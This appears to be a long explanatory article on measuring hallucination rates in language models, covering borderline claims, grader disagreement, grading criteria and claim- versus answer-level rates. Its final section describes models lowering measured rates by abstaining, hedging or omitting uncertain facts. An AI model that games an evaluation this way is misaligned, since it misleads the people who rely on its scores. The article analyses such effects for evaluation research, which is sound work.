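Like FACTSCORE, Romero's measure is also sensitive to how one splits the text. Suppose a description gives two resistances as 90 and 240 ohms when the measured values are 100 and 200. The claims score 0.9 and 0.8, an average of 0.85. Replacing "240 ohms" with the equivalent pair "at least 240 ohms" and "at most 240 ohms" raises the average to 0.9, because "at most 240 ohms" is true.

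A high average score can hide a serious failure. If the second resistance had to be within 20 ohms of the measured value for a device to work, the description would be useless despite its score of 0.85. Romero recommends checking such requirements separately. For the clockmaker, that means setting a limit on how much time the clock may lose and failing any claim that would make it lose more, however well the rest of the answer scores.

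### Telling an idealization from a mistake

Some textbook statements are just wrong. A well-known explanation of how wings work goes like this:

1. The top of a wing is more curved than the bottom, so air that passes over it has further to travel.
2. This air has to reach the back of the wing at the same time as the air that passes underneath.
3. It must therefore move faster.
4. Faster air has lower pressure, so the wing gets pushed up.

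Air does move faster over the top of a wing that is producing lift, and the pressure there is lower. But nothing makes the two streams arrive together, and the upper one arrives first. The wing gets its lift by deflecting air downwards. Like (c), the equal-transit-time explanation is short, familiar and useful for passing exams, but three questions help a grader tell them apart.

**Does the statement become exact in a stated limit?** Claim (c) becomes exact as the swings get smaller, as long as the pendulum stays in one place. The limit must also preserve whatever the statement is supposed to explain. The equal-time explanation fails this requirement. The two streams do take equal times to pass a symmetrical wing held level, but that wing has no lift.

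**Is the error small for the purpose?** Suppose a four-seat plane flies at 60 metres per second and the path over its wings is 2% longer than the path underneath. If the air took equal time over both paths, the upper air would move at 61.2 metres per second. For those speeds, the standard formula relating speed to pressure gives a difference of about 90 pascals. If the plane has a mass of 1,100 kilograms and 16 square metres of wing, it needs about 670 pascals to stay up, so the equal-time explanation accounts for only about an eighth of its weight.

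**Does it give the right cause?** A pendulum's length governs its period, so a pupil who relies on (c) will correctly predict the effect of lengthening the pendulum. A pupil who believes the equal-time explanation will expect a wing with equally long surfaces to produce no lift, but such wings work well when tilted, and stunt planes often have them.

The table applies the questions to some of the examples above.

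| Statement | Exact in a limit? | Small error? | Right cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c), for a school pupil | yes | yes | yes |
| (c), for a clockmaker | yes | no | incomplete |
| The law of gravitation, as the total force in a hydrogen atom | yes, as the charges shrink to zero | no | incomplete |
| Hardy–Weinberg proportions in a small village | yes, as the population grows and the other conditions hold | often not | not a causal claim |
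| Equal-time explanation of lift | only when there is no lift | no | no |

The questions don't always give a clear result. The Hardy–Weinberg model can fail the test of error even when it is useful, because biologists learn most from populations that depart from it. A grader therefore has to look at how an answer uses the model. "Without migration or selection, we would expect 48%" is a fair baseline for comparison, but "48% of the villagers have one copy of each allele" is a claim about real people, so the true figure has to be close to 48%.

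The question about causes can also be hard to answer. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing any mechanism. Bohr's model predicts hydrogen's main wavelengths well, so "Electrons orbit the nucleus like planets" could look harmless to a grader who checked only the numbers. A grader has to know the physics to see that the picture is wrong.

The commonly used labels do not capture these distinctions. Under OpenAI's scheme or Saeed and Razniewski's, (c) might be labeled false, like the equal-time explanation, or true, like Huygens's invention of the clock. The resulting rate would not show how many of the claims were idealizations.

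An idealization can also lead to a mistake later in the same answer. Suppose a chatbot states (c) and then adds, "So your clock will keep the same time whether its pendulum swings 3 degrees or 20." This follows from (c) taken literally, but the clock would lose nearly 11 minutes more each day with the wider swing. A grader can excuse the first sentence as a simplification for small swings, but not the second, which applies it to a large one.

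## How often do graders disagree, and about what?

Two graders who both know how pendulums behave can still give claim (c) opposite verdicts, because one takes "depends only on length" as a statement about small swings and the other takes it literally. Graders may also disagree because one of them misread the claim or missed a web page. More careful checking can correct those errors, but it can't settle which interpretation of the claim is right.

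### Disputed verdicts in 14 datasets

The most detailed attempt to separate mistakes from ambiguity is by Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected 1,749 claims from 14 datasets that researchers use to test graders. Each claim comes with a document and a human verdict on whether the document supports it, so this is a test of reference faithfulness. They looked for doubtful verdicts in three steps:

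1. Four language models graded every claim. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human verdict.
2. Another language model checked whether the dissenting explanations were complete, coherent and soundly reasoned. Explanations for 344 claims passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these claims. They recorded whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

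When both readers found the reasoning correct and nothing debatable, they concluded that the original human verdict was wrong. When both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they concluded that the model was wrong. They classed everything else as ambiguous. The two readers agreed only 52% of the time at first, so they rechecked many of the conflicting cases to correct their own mistakes.

| Result | Claims | Share of the 344 reviewed | Share of all 1,749 |
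|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Human verdict wrong | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Model wrong | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

The 9.1% is a lower bound, because nobody reviewed a claim if all four models agreed with the human verdict. A claim like (d) would not have been reviewed if the original annotator and all four models had allowed for rounding. Seo and colleagues had also used a language model to discard claims that looked ambiguous or uncheckable on their own, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." That filter removed about 42% of the claims it was applied to, though some of those were probably clear enough. However, a few of the 159 may be plain mistakes that went unnoticed in the second review.

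They sorted the ambiguous claims by main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The claim gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it |
| Language | 29.6% | A key word has several meanings, or the claim is vague |
| Background knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that H₂O is water |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document says 1000.3 and the claim says 1000 |
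| Other | 2.5% | |

Claim (d) would belong under numbers, and (e) and (f) probably under language. Claim (c) fits none of the categories, because they don't cover simplified models. Only 16 of the 1,749 claims were ambiguous mainly because of a number. But many of the datasets consist of news summaries, meeting transcripts and answers to general questions, and explanations of physics would probably contain more rounded figures. The share of claims counted as ambiguous also depends on definitions. Ding and colleagues labeled sentences that need outside knowledge separately, and called under 1% ambiguous.

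### How cleaning the data changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues then removed the ambiguous claims, corrected the mistaken verdicts and compared nine graders before and after. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. The last column uses the original human verdicts.

| Grader | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
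| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check claims, fell from second place to fifth. On the original data, it had ranked above o1, a much larger OpenAI model.

The scores on the ambiguous claims are strikingly low, since random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the datasets label ambiguous cases by different conventions. But the way the claims were selected could produce low scores even if the conventions were the same. A claim was included only if a language model had generated an argument against the human verdict, and other language models are likely to generate similar arguments.

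The selection may also have exaggerated MiniCheck's fall. Reviewers could overturn a human verdict only if at least one of the four models used for selection gave a different verdict. If only MiniCheck differed, the human verdict stood, even if MiniCheck was right. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and probably shares some of their tendencies.

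The graders also differed in strictness. o1 accepted all 16 claims with ambiguous numbers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted 11 and MiniCheck accepted 5. The sample is small, but it suggests that o1 would be more likely than MiniCheck to accept "two seconds". A model's strictness can also change with the prompt. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the grading prompt, the share of linguistically ambiguous claims that o1 accepted fell from 81% to 55%.

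### Careless mistakes and different readings

People who check claims without seeing a machine's verdict disagree as well. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned yes-or-no questions from real web searches into almost 11,000 claims. Two people compared each claim with each section of a Wikipedia article, and three more joined them if the section seemed to contain evidence. The annotators agreed completely on 63,201 sections. The splits were as follows, and the groups may overlap:

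- 20,366 sections between "supported" and "neutral"
- 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral"
- 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted".

Most of the disputes were therefore about whether the evidence was sufficient, rather than whether it supported or contradicted the claim. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only 0.36.

Carelessness explains some of the disagreement between graders, but probably not most of it. Thorne and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 pieces of annotators' work by hand and found that 3.2% broke the guidelines. They did not count differences of opinion as errors. For 15% of the claims, some sections supported the claim and others refuted it, often because the claim left out a place or time, as "The legal drinking age is 18" does. The final version of the study, *AmbiFC* (2024), found that disagreement correlated strongly with such missing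 details and with reasoning about probabilities.

Song and colleagues looked at individual disputes when they tested VERISCORE. Three people checked 50 claims against search results and agreed unanimously on 41 of them (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.73). The other nine disputes had four sources:

- Someone made a mistake, such as misreading a name.
- People interpreted the claim or the evidence differently, for example when the claim had "can" and the evidence had "could".
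- The claim was long and complicated.
- The evidence supported the claim only indirectly, and someone missed the connection.

More time or a second look could resolve most of these, but not a difference over how to interpret the words. Song and colleagues found another example while rechecking claims that the annotators had judged inconclusive: "As a battery discharges, the chemical reactions inside the battery slow down." If the claim describes what happens when a battery starts to discharge, a popular science article weakly contradicts it, but if it means that the reactions gradually slow as the battery runs down, the article doesn't address it.

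Annotators often know when they are on uncertain ground. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, had five people check 560 claims about news stories and tick a box if they felt unsure. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa:

| Claims | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All | 0.49 |
| No annotator was unsure (56% of claims) | 0.68 |
| At least one annotator was unsure | 0.38 |

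A review of the disputes found some mistakes and some reasonable differences in interpretation, but didn't report how many there were of each. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), which studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, found that individual annotators can recognize ambiguity. A benchmark could therefore find many of its borderline claims by asking graders whether they are sure.

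A tick in the box doesn't show why an annotator was unsure, however. Metropolitansky and Larson also offered a label for conflicting evidence, and told annotators to use it if a claim was true on one reading and false on another. Their example was "India is larger than China", which is true of population and false of area. Only 1.6% of all labels were of this type, although at least one annotator was unsure about 44% of the claims. Some annotators may have doubted the strength of the evidence, and others may have felt uneasy without noticing a second reading.

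Graders can also disagree because nobody has told them what to count as true. Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, had people judge AI-generated claims about conversations between customers and call-centre staff, such as why a customer chose an insurance plan. Without guidelines, the kappa between two annotators was 0.28. It rose to 0.58 after Shin and colleagues gave them a four-step procedure that specified which words needed explicit evidence and which could rest on implied evidence. This shows that the annotators had been applying different standards, but not that the new standard was right.

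### Does a reviewer who sides with the machine prove it right?

A 2024 study compared verdicts from SAFE, which checks claims with Google searches, with those of crowd workers on about 16,000 claims from FACTSCORE's biographies. The verdicts matched 72% of the time. SAFE's developers then researched 100 of the disagreements themselves, using the whole web, and sided with SAFE in 76. But the crowd workers had been judging whether Wikipedia supported each claim, so a worker who correctly followed the instructions and rejected a true claim that Wikipedia didn't mention was counted as wrong.

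OpenAI reported in August 2025 that its grader for ChatGPT conversations agreed with people 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, and took this as a reason to trust the grader.

That may be right, because a grader with web access can look up every date, while people get tired. But OpenAI's system card does not explain how the reviewers treated borderline claims. Suppose a person passes (c) as an ordinary textbook statement, and the grader fails it and cites a page about wide swings. A reviewer who reads that explanation will see that the physics is correct and may conclude that the person missed an error. But the person may have known about wide swings and thought them irrelevant to a pupil. The reviewer would then have adopted the grader's strict reading without showing that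 it was right. A fairer test would have reviewers decide how to read the claim before they see either verdict.

Disputed claims are common enough that a small change in how graders handle them could easily shift a score by more than the difference between two models. If every verdict was either true or false, disagreement on 25% of claims means that either the grader or the people marked at least 12.5% of claims as false. OpenAI later reported that about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect. The comparison is rough because the samples differ.

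Machine graders catch errors that experts miss. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and about four-fifths of the test claims contained deliberate errors. The experts were right about only 60.8% of the test claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and explanations of three increasingly strong AI agents.

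The experts did not simply defer to the agents. In an analysis of the test claims, they replaced a wrong verdict with an agent's correct one in 22% of cases, and an agent's wrong verdict misled them in 3%. In another 13%, they kept a correct verdict when the agent was wrong.

Huang and colleagues planted errors that they could confirm were wrong, so these results are good evidence about oversights but weak evidence about borderline claims. The test also favored suspicious experts, since one who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored about 80%.

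A second part of the study is more relevant to borderline claims. Huang and colleagues ran their own grader on existing benchmarks and examined where it disagreed with the stored verdicts. For SciFact, which tests scientific claims, they compared the grader's verdicts with the benchmark's evidence. For Factcheck-Bench, they had people relabel disputed claims without knowing the earlier verdicts.

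| Benchmark | Agreement with stored verdicts | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 82.0% | 93.0% |

By these estimates, more than 60% of the grader's apparent errors on each benchmark were not clear errors. Some involved ambiguous or underspecified claims, and others involved verdicts that didn't match the evidence. As graders improve, such cases will probably make up a growing share of the disagreements. The estimated accuracy is somewhat high, though, because it counts the grader as right on claims that have no single right answer.

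### Equal accuracy, different error rates

Machine graders also disagree with one another, even when they are about equally accurate. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five graders on 14 test sets drawn from 11 datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, but on 5 of the 14 test sets, fewer than half of the claims rejected by at least one of these two graders were rejected by both. A developer who used one of them to find a chatbot's errors would therefore fix different errors from a developer who used the other.

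Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a grader accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. On a set of questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but its two figures were nearly the reverse. If e is the true share of unsupported claims, the rate that a grader reports is

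reported rate = e × (share of unsupported claims rejected) + (1 − e) × (share of supported claims rejected)

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's claims are unsupported. A grader with GPT-4 Turbo's figures would report

0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 36%

while a grader with exactly the reverse figures would report

0.2 × 0.68 + 0.8 × 0.47 = 51%

Both are far too high, and the 15-point gap between them comes entirely from their strictness.

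Godbole and Jia found such gaps in real data. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, and another grader with the same balanced accuracy overestimated it by 11.2 points. The errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points when one unsupported claim failed the whole summary.

Graders were more reliable when comparing chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether two chatbots differed significantly for 26% of pairs, and Bespoke-MiniCheck for 20%. But when people had found one chatbot significantly better, no grader found the other significantly better. The graders may be somewhat more accurate than all these figures suggest, because every disagreement with the human verdicts counts as a grader error, and Seo and colleagues found mistakes in data from the same collection.

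### Remove, adjudicate or keep the spread

Suppose ten graders check the eight claims in the pupil's answer. They agree about the four easy claims. For the borderline ones, four graders mark (c) false, two mark (d) false, one marks (e) false and six mark (f) false. The claim-level hallucination rate then depends on what the benchmark does with the disputes:

| Response | False claims | Hallucination rate |
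|---|---|---|
| Remove the disputed claims | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Adjudicate by a strict reading | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |
| Adjudicate by a loose reading | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Average all the verdicts | 2.3 of 8 | 29% |

Removing disputed claims makes sense for testing graders, because you can't mark a grader wrong on a claim with no agreed answer. Shin and colleagues dropped 84 such claims and kept 410. As expected, this raised kappa, from 0.58 to 0.82. But their benchmark no longer tests hard questions, such as whether a customer who was "concerned" about a missing insurance card was also "frustrated". Removal is less suitable for testing chatbots, because their users still see the borderline claims. Seo and colleagues at least kept their disputed claims as a separate dataset for others to study.

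Adjudication works well when someone has overlooked evidence. Huang and colleagues propose a system in which a grader that disagrees with a stored verdict must submit its evidence. An expert or a trusted AI agent compares this with the existing explanation and changes the benchmark if the new case is stronger. The initial checking took about two-thirds of the experts' time, and the three rounds of review took the rest. But new evidence won't settle (c), because both sides already accept the physics. An adjudicator would have to choose a reading, and the next one could choose differently. Huang and colleagues also note that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the habits of the graders that challenge it, so they plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

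The third option is to store the spread of verdicts, so that (f) counts as 60% false. Models can be trained to predict this spread, and *AmbiFC* got its best results from a system trained this way. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), which covers images and text more generally, found that such training brought models' predictions 32% closer to the annotators' spread, by a standard statistical measure, without reducing accuracy.

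The spread takes more work to collect because several people have to check each claim. It also mixes mistakes with differences in interpretation. If four graders out of ten marked (a) false because they misread 1656 as 1665, the record would look the same as a four-to-six split over how to interpret (c). Someone would have to correct the misreadings first, through a review like the one by Seo and colleagues. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest recording the spread alongside a single verdict, which would still let a benchmark report one overall rate.

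## How far do grading choices move a hallucination rate?

The pupil's answer about the pendulum clock contains eight claims, of which one is plainly false and four are borderline. For any answer with N claims, F of them plainly false and B borderline, the claim-level hallucination rate depends on what the grader does with B:

| Treatment of borderline claims | Claim-level rate | Pupil's answer |
|---|---|---|
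| Count them as true (loose reading) | F ÷ N | 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% |
| Leave them out | F ÷ (N − B) | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Count them as false (strict reading) | (F + B) ÷ N | 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5% |

The strict and loose rates differ by B ÷ N, the share of claims that are borderline. This share is close to zero for a list of birth dates and may be large for an explanation of a mechanism. Leaving out the borderline claims doubles the pupil's loose rate, because it halves the denominator. It can still look like a neutral compromise, because the result always lies between the loose and strict rates.

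### When two models change places

The treatment of borderline claims affects two models unequally if one makes more of them, which matters even to a reader who only wants to know which model is better. Suppose two models make 100 claims each. Model A makes 5 false claims and 20 borderline ones, perhaps because it explains things in simple terms, while model B makes 8 false claims and 4 borderline ones.

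| Treatment of borderline claims | Model A | Model B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as true | 5% | 8% | A |
| Leave them out | 6.3% | 8.3% | A |
| Count them as false | 25% | 12% | B |

Most graders fail some borderline claims and pass others. If a grader fails a share s of the borderline claims, model A's hallucination rate is (5 + 20s)% and model B's is (8 + 4s)%. The two rates are equal when s is 3/16, so B has the lower rate when the grader fails more than about 19% of the borderline claims.

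Reported improvements depend on the same choice. Suppose a developer cuts a model's plain errors from 8 to 4 per 100 claims and leaves 20 borderline claims as they were. The measured hallucination rate falls by 50% under a loose grader that accepts the borderline claims, but only from 28% to 24%, or by about 14%, under a strict grader that counts them as errors.

The effect is larger when a single false claim fails the whole answer. Suppose that each claim in a ten-claim answer independently has a 1% chance of being false and a 5% chance of being borderline. The claim-level rate is 1% on the loose reading and 6% on the strict one. The share of answers with at least one failed claim is

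1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10% on the loose reading, and 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46% on the strict one.

### Unsupported or false

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) used real answers to measure the effect of a different grading choice, whether to grade for faithfulness to a reference answer or for factual correctness. The two criteria give opposite verdicts on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference.

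Three small open-weight models each answered the same 300 questions, drawn from three benchmarks including TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using web searches where the reference answer wasn't enough. A second person labeled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them (a kappa of 0.81).

Seven language models then graded the same answers with different prompts. The first prompt told them to count as a hallucination anything the reference answer didn't support, and not to use outside knowledge. The second told them that a detail missing from the reference answer is a hallucination only if it is false. The table gives the share of Mistral-7B's 300 answers that each grader marked as hallucinated, calculated from the study's error counts. Humans labeled 51% of these answers as hallucinated.

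| Grader | First prompt (reference faithfulness) | Second prompt (factual correctness) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 68.7% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 52.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed 297 of the 300 answers under the first prompt and 176 under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 failed nearly the same number under both, perhaps because it accepted true additions under either prompt. Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why the two models differed so much. A developer who used the first prompt could therefore report that Mistral-7B hallucinates in about half of its answers if Claude Opus 4.7 graded them, or in nearly all of them if GPT-5.4 did.

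A grader can arrive at nearly the same hallucination rate as a person while disagreeing about individual answers. Under the first prompt, Claude failed 28 answers that the person had passed and passed 18 that the person had failed, so most of these errors cancelled out in the total.

The second prompt did not help every grader. Llama-3-8B passed 117 of the 153 answers that the human grader had failed. It also gave Mistral-7B the lowest hallucination rate of the three models that answered the questions, although Mistral-7B had the highest rate according to the human labels. Under both prompts, the four OpenAI and Anthropic graders ranked the three models in the same order as the human labels did.

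Researchers who test hallucination detectors often label answers with simpler software, and the choice of software can shift the rate just as far. A program that checks whether an answer follows logically from the reference marked 96% of Mistral-7B's answers as hallucinated, while one that measures overlap in wording marked 28%.

### Separating the criterion from the prompt

The two prompts differed in detail as well as criterion. The first was short, while the second had numbered rules and a decision tree, and the extra guidance alone might improve grading. Valjakka and colleagues therefore wrote two more prompts, a structured one for reference faithfulness and a short one for factual correctness. GPT-5-mini graded all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. Human annotators had labeled 44.6% of these answers as hallucinated.

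| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| Factual correctness | 43.8% | 44.1% |

Changing the criterion moved the answer-level rate by 29 points with short prompts and 34 points with structured ones. Adding structure to the prompts moved the rate by at most 5 points, and for reference faithfulness it moved the rate further from the human figure. The short factual-correctness prompt needed only a brief definition and one sentence saying that true information absent from the reference is not a hallucination.

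A further test suggests that the added details were the cause. When Valjakka and colleagues removed these details from a set of answers and regraded the answers under the first prompt, the grader wrongly failed 23.2% of the acceptable answers, down from 52.9%.

The study tests unsupported additions, not idealized claims, so it does not show how much a hallucination rate would change if graders read "A pendulum's period depends only on its length" differently. Under the second prompt, graders judge whether a specific detail is false, so they must decide whether "two seconds" is false when the period is 2.006 seconds. Because that prompt does not count vague answers as hallucinations, claim (f), that pendulum clocks run slow in summer, might pass, but only if graders consider it vague.

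The answers were also short, and the graders agreed with the person less often on longer ones. With the second prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the person on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. An explanation of a pendulum clock could easily be longer than 96 tokens.

### Claims, answers and major errors

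Even with the criterion settled, a developer can count false claims or answers that contain one, and can include or ignore minor errors. OpenAI reported two reductions for GPT-5 on prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations:

| Comparison | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

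If errors were independent and answers stayed the same length, counting answers instead of claims would make the reduction slightly smaller, so it doesn't explain the larger figures in the last column. For example, if the share of false claims falls by 65%, from 5% to 1.75%, the share of ten-claim answers with at least one false claim falls by about 60%, from 40% to 16%.

One possible explanation is that major errors fell more than minor ones. Another is that the answers got shorter. If the newer model in this example made only five claims per answer, the share of answers with an error would fall by 79%, though each claim would be no more reliable than before. A developer that reports an answer-level rate should therefore also report the number of claims per answer.

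The pattern reversed for a later pair of models. According to Aigazine, the share of incorrect claims fell by 47%, from 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 34%, from 8.8% to 5.8%.

OpenAI has since changed both the prompts and how severe an error must be to count. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, kept the earlier approach, but *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra count answers with any factual error.

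| Model | Prompts | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | typical conversations | any error | major errors only |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | typical conversations | any error | major errors only |
| GPT-5.6 (August 2026) | factual questions, conversations flagged by users, and high-stakes questions | any error | any error |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | conversations flagged by users | not reported | any error |

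The OpenAI card for Astra also reports how often the model repeats a mistake that a user flagged. This measure avoids most of the argument about borderline claims, because a user has already objected to the statement, but it can't detect new mistakes.

The choice of prompts also matters. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two models it released in August 2026, made over 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On the other two sets of prompts, the reduction was only about 30%.

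Rates can also change without any announced change of method. In September 2026, Astra's rate was briefly revised from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was revised from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's before the revision and 79% lower after it. An engineer at Snorkel AI told Forlini that teams often still adjust grading settings, among other things, in the last days before a launch.

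### When a claim needs a source

According to Aigazine, GPT-5.2 Thinking gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong. On *HalluHard*, the same model had a hallucination rate of 53.8% without web search and 38.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate of any model tested, 30.2%, but its rate without web search was 60.0%.

Much of the gap probably comes from harder questions. HalluHard has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. The test is also stricter. Outside programming, a model must cite sources for its factual claims, and a claim fails if the cited source is wrong or doesn't support it. One failed claim cited the real SimpleQA paper for the statement that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over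 time.

The two parts of this test can favour different models. For the questions about research papers, with web search, the failure rates were:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Claim not supported by its source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.0% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking would rank slightly ahead of Claude on a benchmark that counted only bad references, but it ranks far behind on HalluHard, which also checks the content. HalluHard suggests that the models' choice of sources explains the difference. GPT cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Some of GPT's unsupported claims may therefore be true, so the hallucination rate measures how well a model documents its claims as well as how often it is wrong.

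HalluHard's overall rates also average two different measures, the share of false claims in three subjects and the share of faulty answers in programming. The programming grader looks only for non-existent packages, functions and similar items. Excluding programming raises GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate with web search from 38.2% to 45.7% but hardly changes Opus's.

### Counting every claim equally

A claim-level rate gives the same weight to Huygens's nationality as to the explanation of how the clock works. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how this equal weighting affects scores. They collected long answers to 6,733 questions and used GPT-4o to make two altered versions of each, one omitting the most important piece of information and one falsifying it. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, one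 version dropped the opening sentence that named the Apache, and the other changed "Apache" to "Sioux".

They scored all three versions with FACTSCORE and had GPT-4o label the claims that were vital to answering the question. The table gives the resulting error rates for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
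| Unsupported claims, share of all claims | 17.4% | 17.3% | 23.4% |
| Unsupported claims, share of vital claims | 27.2% | 27.8% | 51.3% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

Getting the main point wrong added only 6 points to the ordinary claim-level rate, because the answers contained about 22 claims on average. Leaving the main point out added nothing, so Wanner and colleagues needed a separate list of facts that a good answer should include to detect the omission. Answers covered 52% of the vital facts on this list, but only 27% when the main point was missing.

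The measure most sensitive to falsified answers also fails 45% of the original answers. Some of these failures are probably real errors, while others may reflect gaps in the grader's evidence documents. GPT-4o altered the answers, ranked the claims and checked them, so its tendencies could affect every step.

Weighting claims by importance would make the pendulum answer's hallucination rate depend more on how borderline claims are treated. Suppose a grader decides that only claims (c) to (f) and (h), that a shorter pendulum swings faster, are vital to the explanation. None of these five is false on the loose reading and four are false on the strict reading, so the claim-level rate for vital claims is either 0% or 80%, compared with 12.5% or 62.5% when all eight claims count. Importance weights would correctly reduce the penalty for calling Huygens French, but the grader would still have to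 choose between the loose and strict readings of the physics.

### Getting a lower rate by saying less

Removing the key fact left the error rate almost unchanged, so a model could leave out an uncertain answer without hurting its score. Declining to answer can lower the rate further. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 includes these SimpleQA results for its main reasoning model and its smallest one. The last two rows can be calculated from the first two.

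| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, share of all questions | 55% | 11% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 40% | 31% |
| No answer, share of all questions | 5% | 58% |
| Wrong, share of questions attempted | 42% | 74% |

OpenAI uses the second row as the hallucination rate. The small model does better by that measure, even though it answers only one question in nine correctly and gets about three-quarters of its attempted answers wrong.

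Ranking models by accuracy alone creates the opposite problem, because it rewards guessing. OpenAI gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing has the higher expected score. On SimpleQA, accuracy alone ranks o4-mini slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% vs. 22%), even though o4-mini answered wrongly far more often (75% vs. 26%).

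OpenAI's remedy is to penalize confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty, and to give partial credit for the latter where they are appropriate. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and no answer scores zero. A model that has a probability p of being right gains from answering if

p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k ÷ (1 + k)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model should be more than 75% sure. On SimpleQA, any penalty above about 0.04 points puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. But with a penalty of one point, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, so a model that never answers beats both with zero. The penalty therefore has to reflect how much harm a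 wrong answer does compared with no answer.

Declining to answer is sometimes the right response. In a separate experiment, the *HalluHard* researchers asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was obscure. A benchmark that treated every refusal as a failure would penalize a model for saying it didn't know of an invented paper.

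A less obvious way to lower the rate is to hedge. Valjakka and colleagues told their annotators to count vague or non-committal answers as hallucinations only if they contained a specific falsehood or contradicted the reference. That is a sensible definition of a hallucination, but it would give a perfect score to "A pendulum clock keeps time by means of its pendulum". The pupil's answer explains much more, but it also makes more claims that could be marked false.

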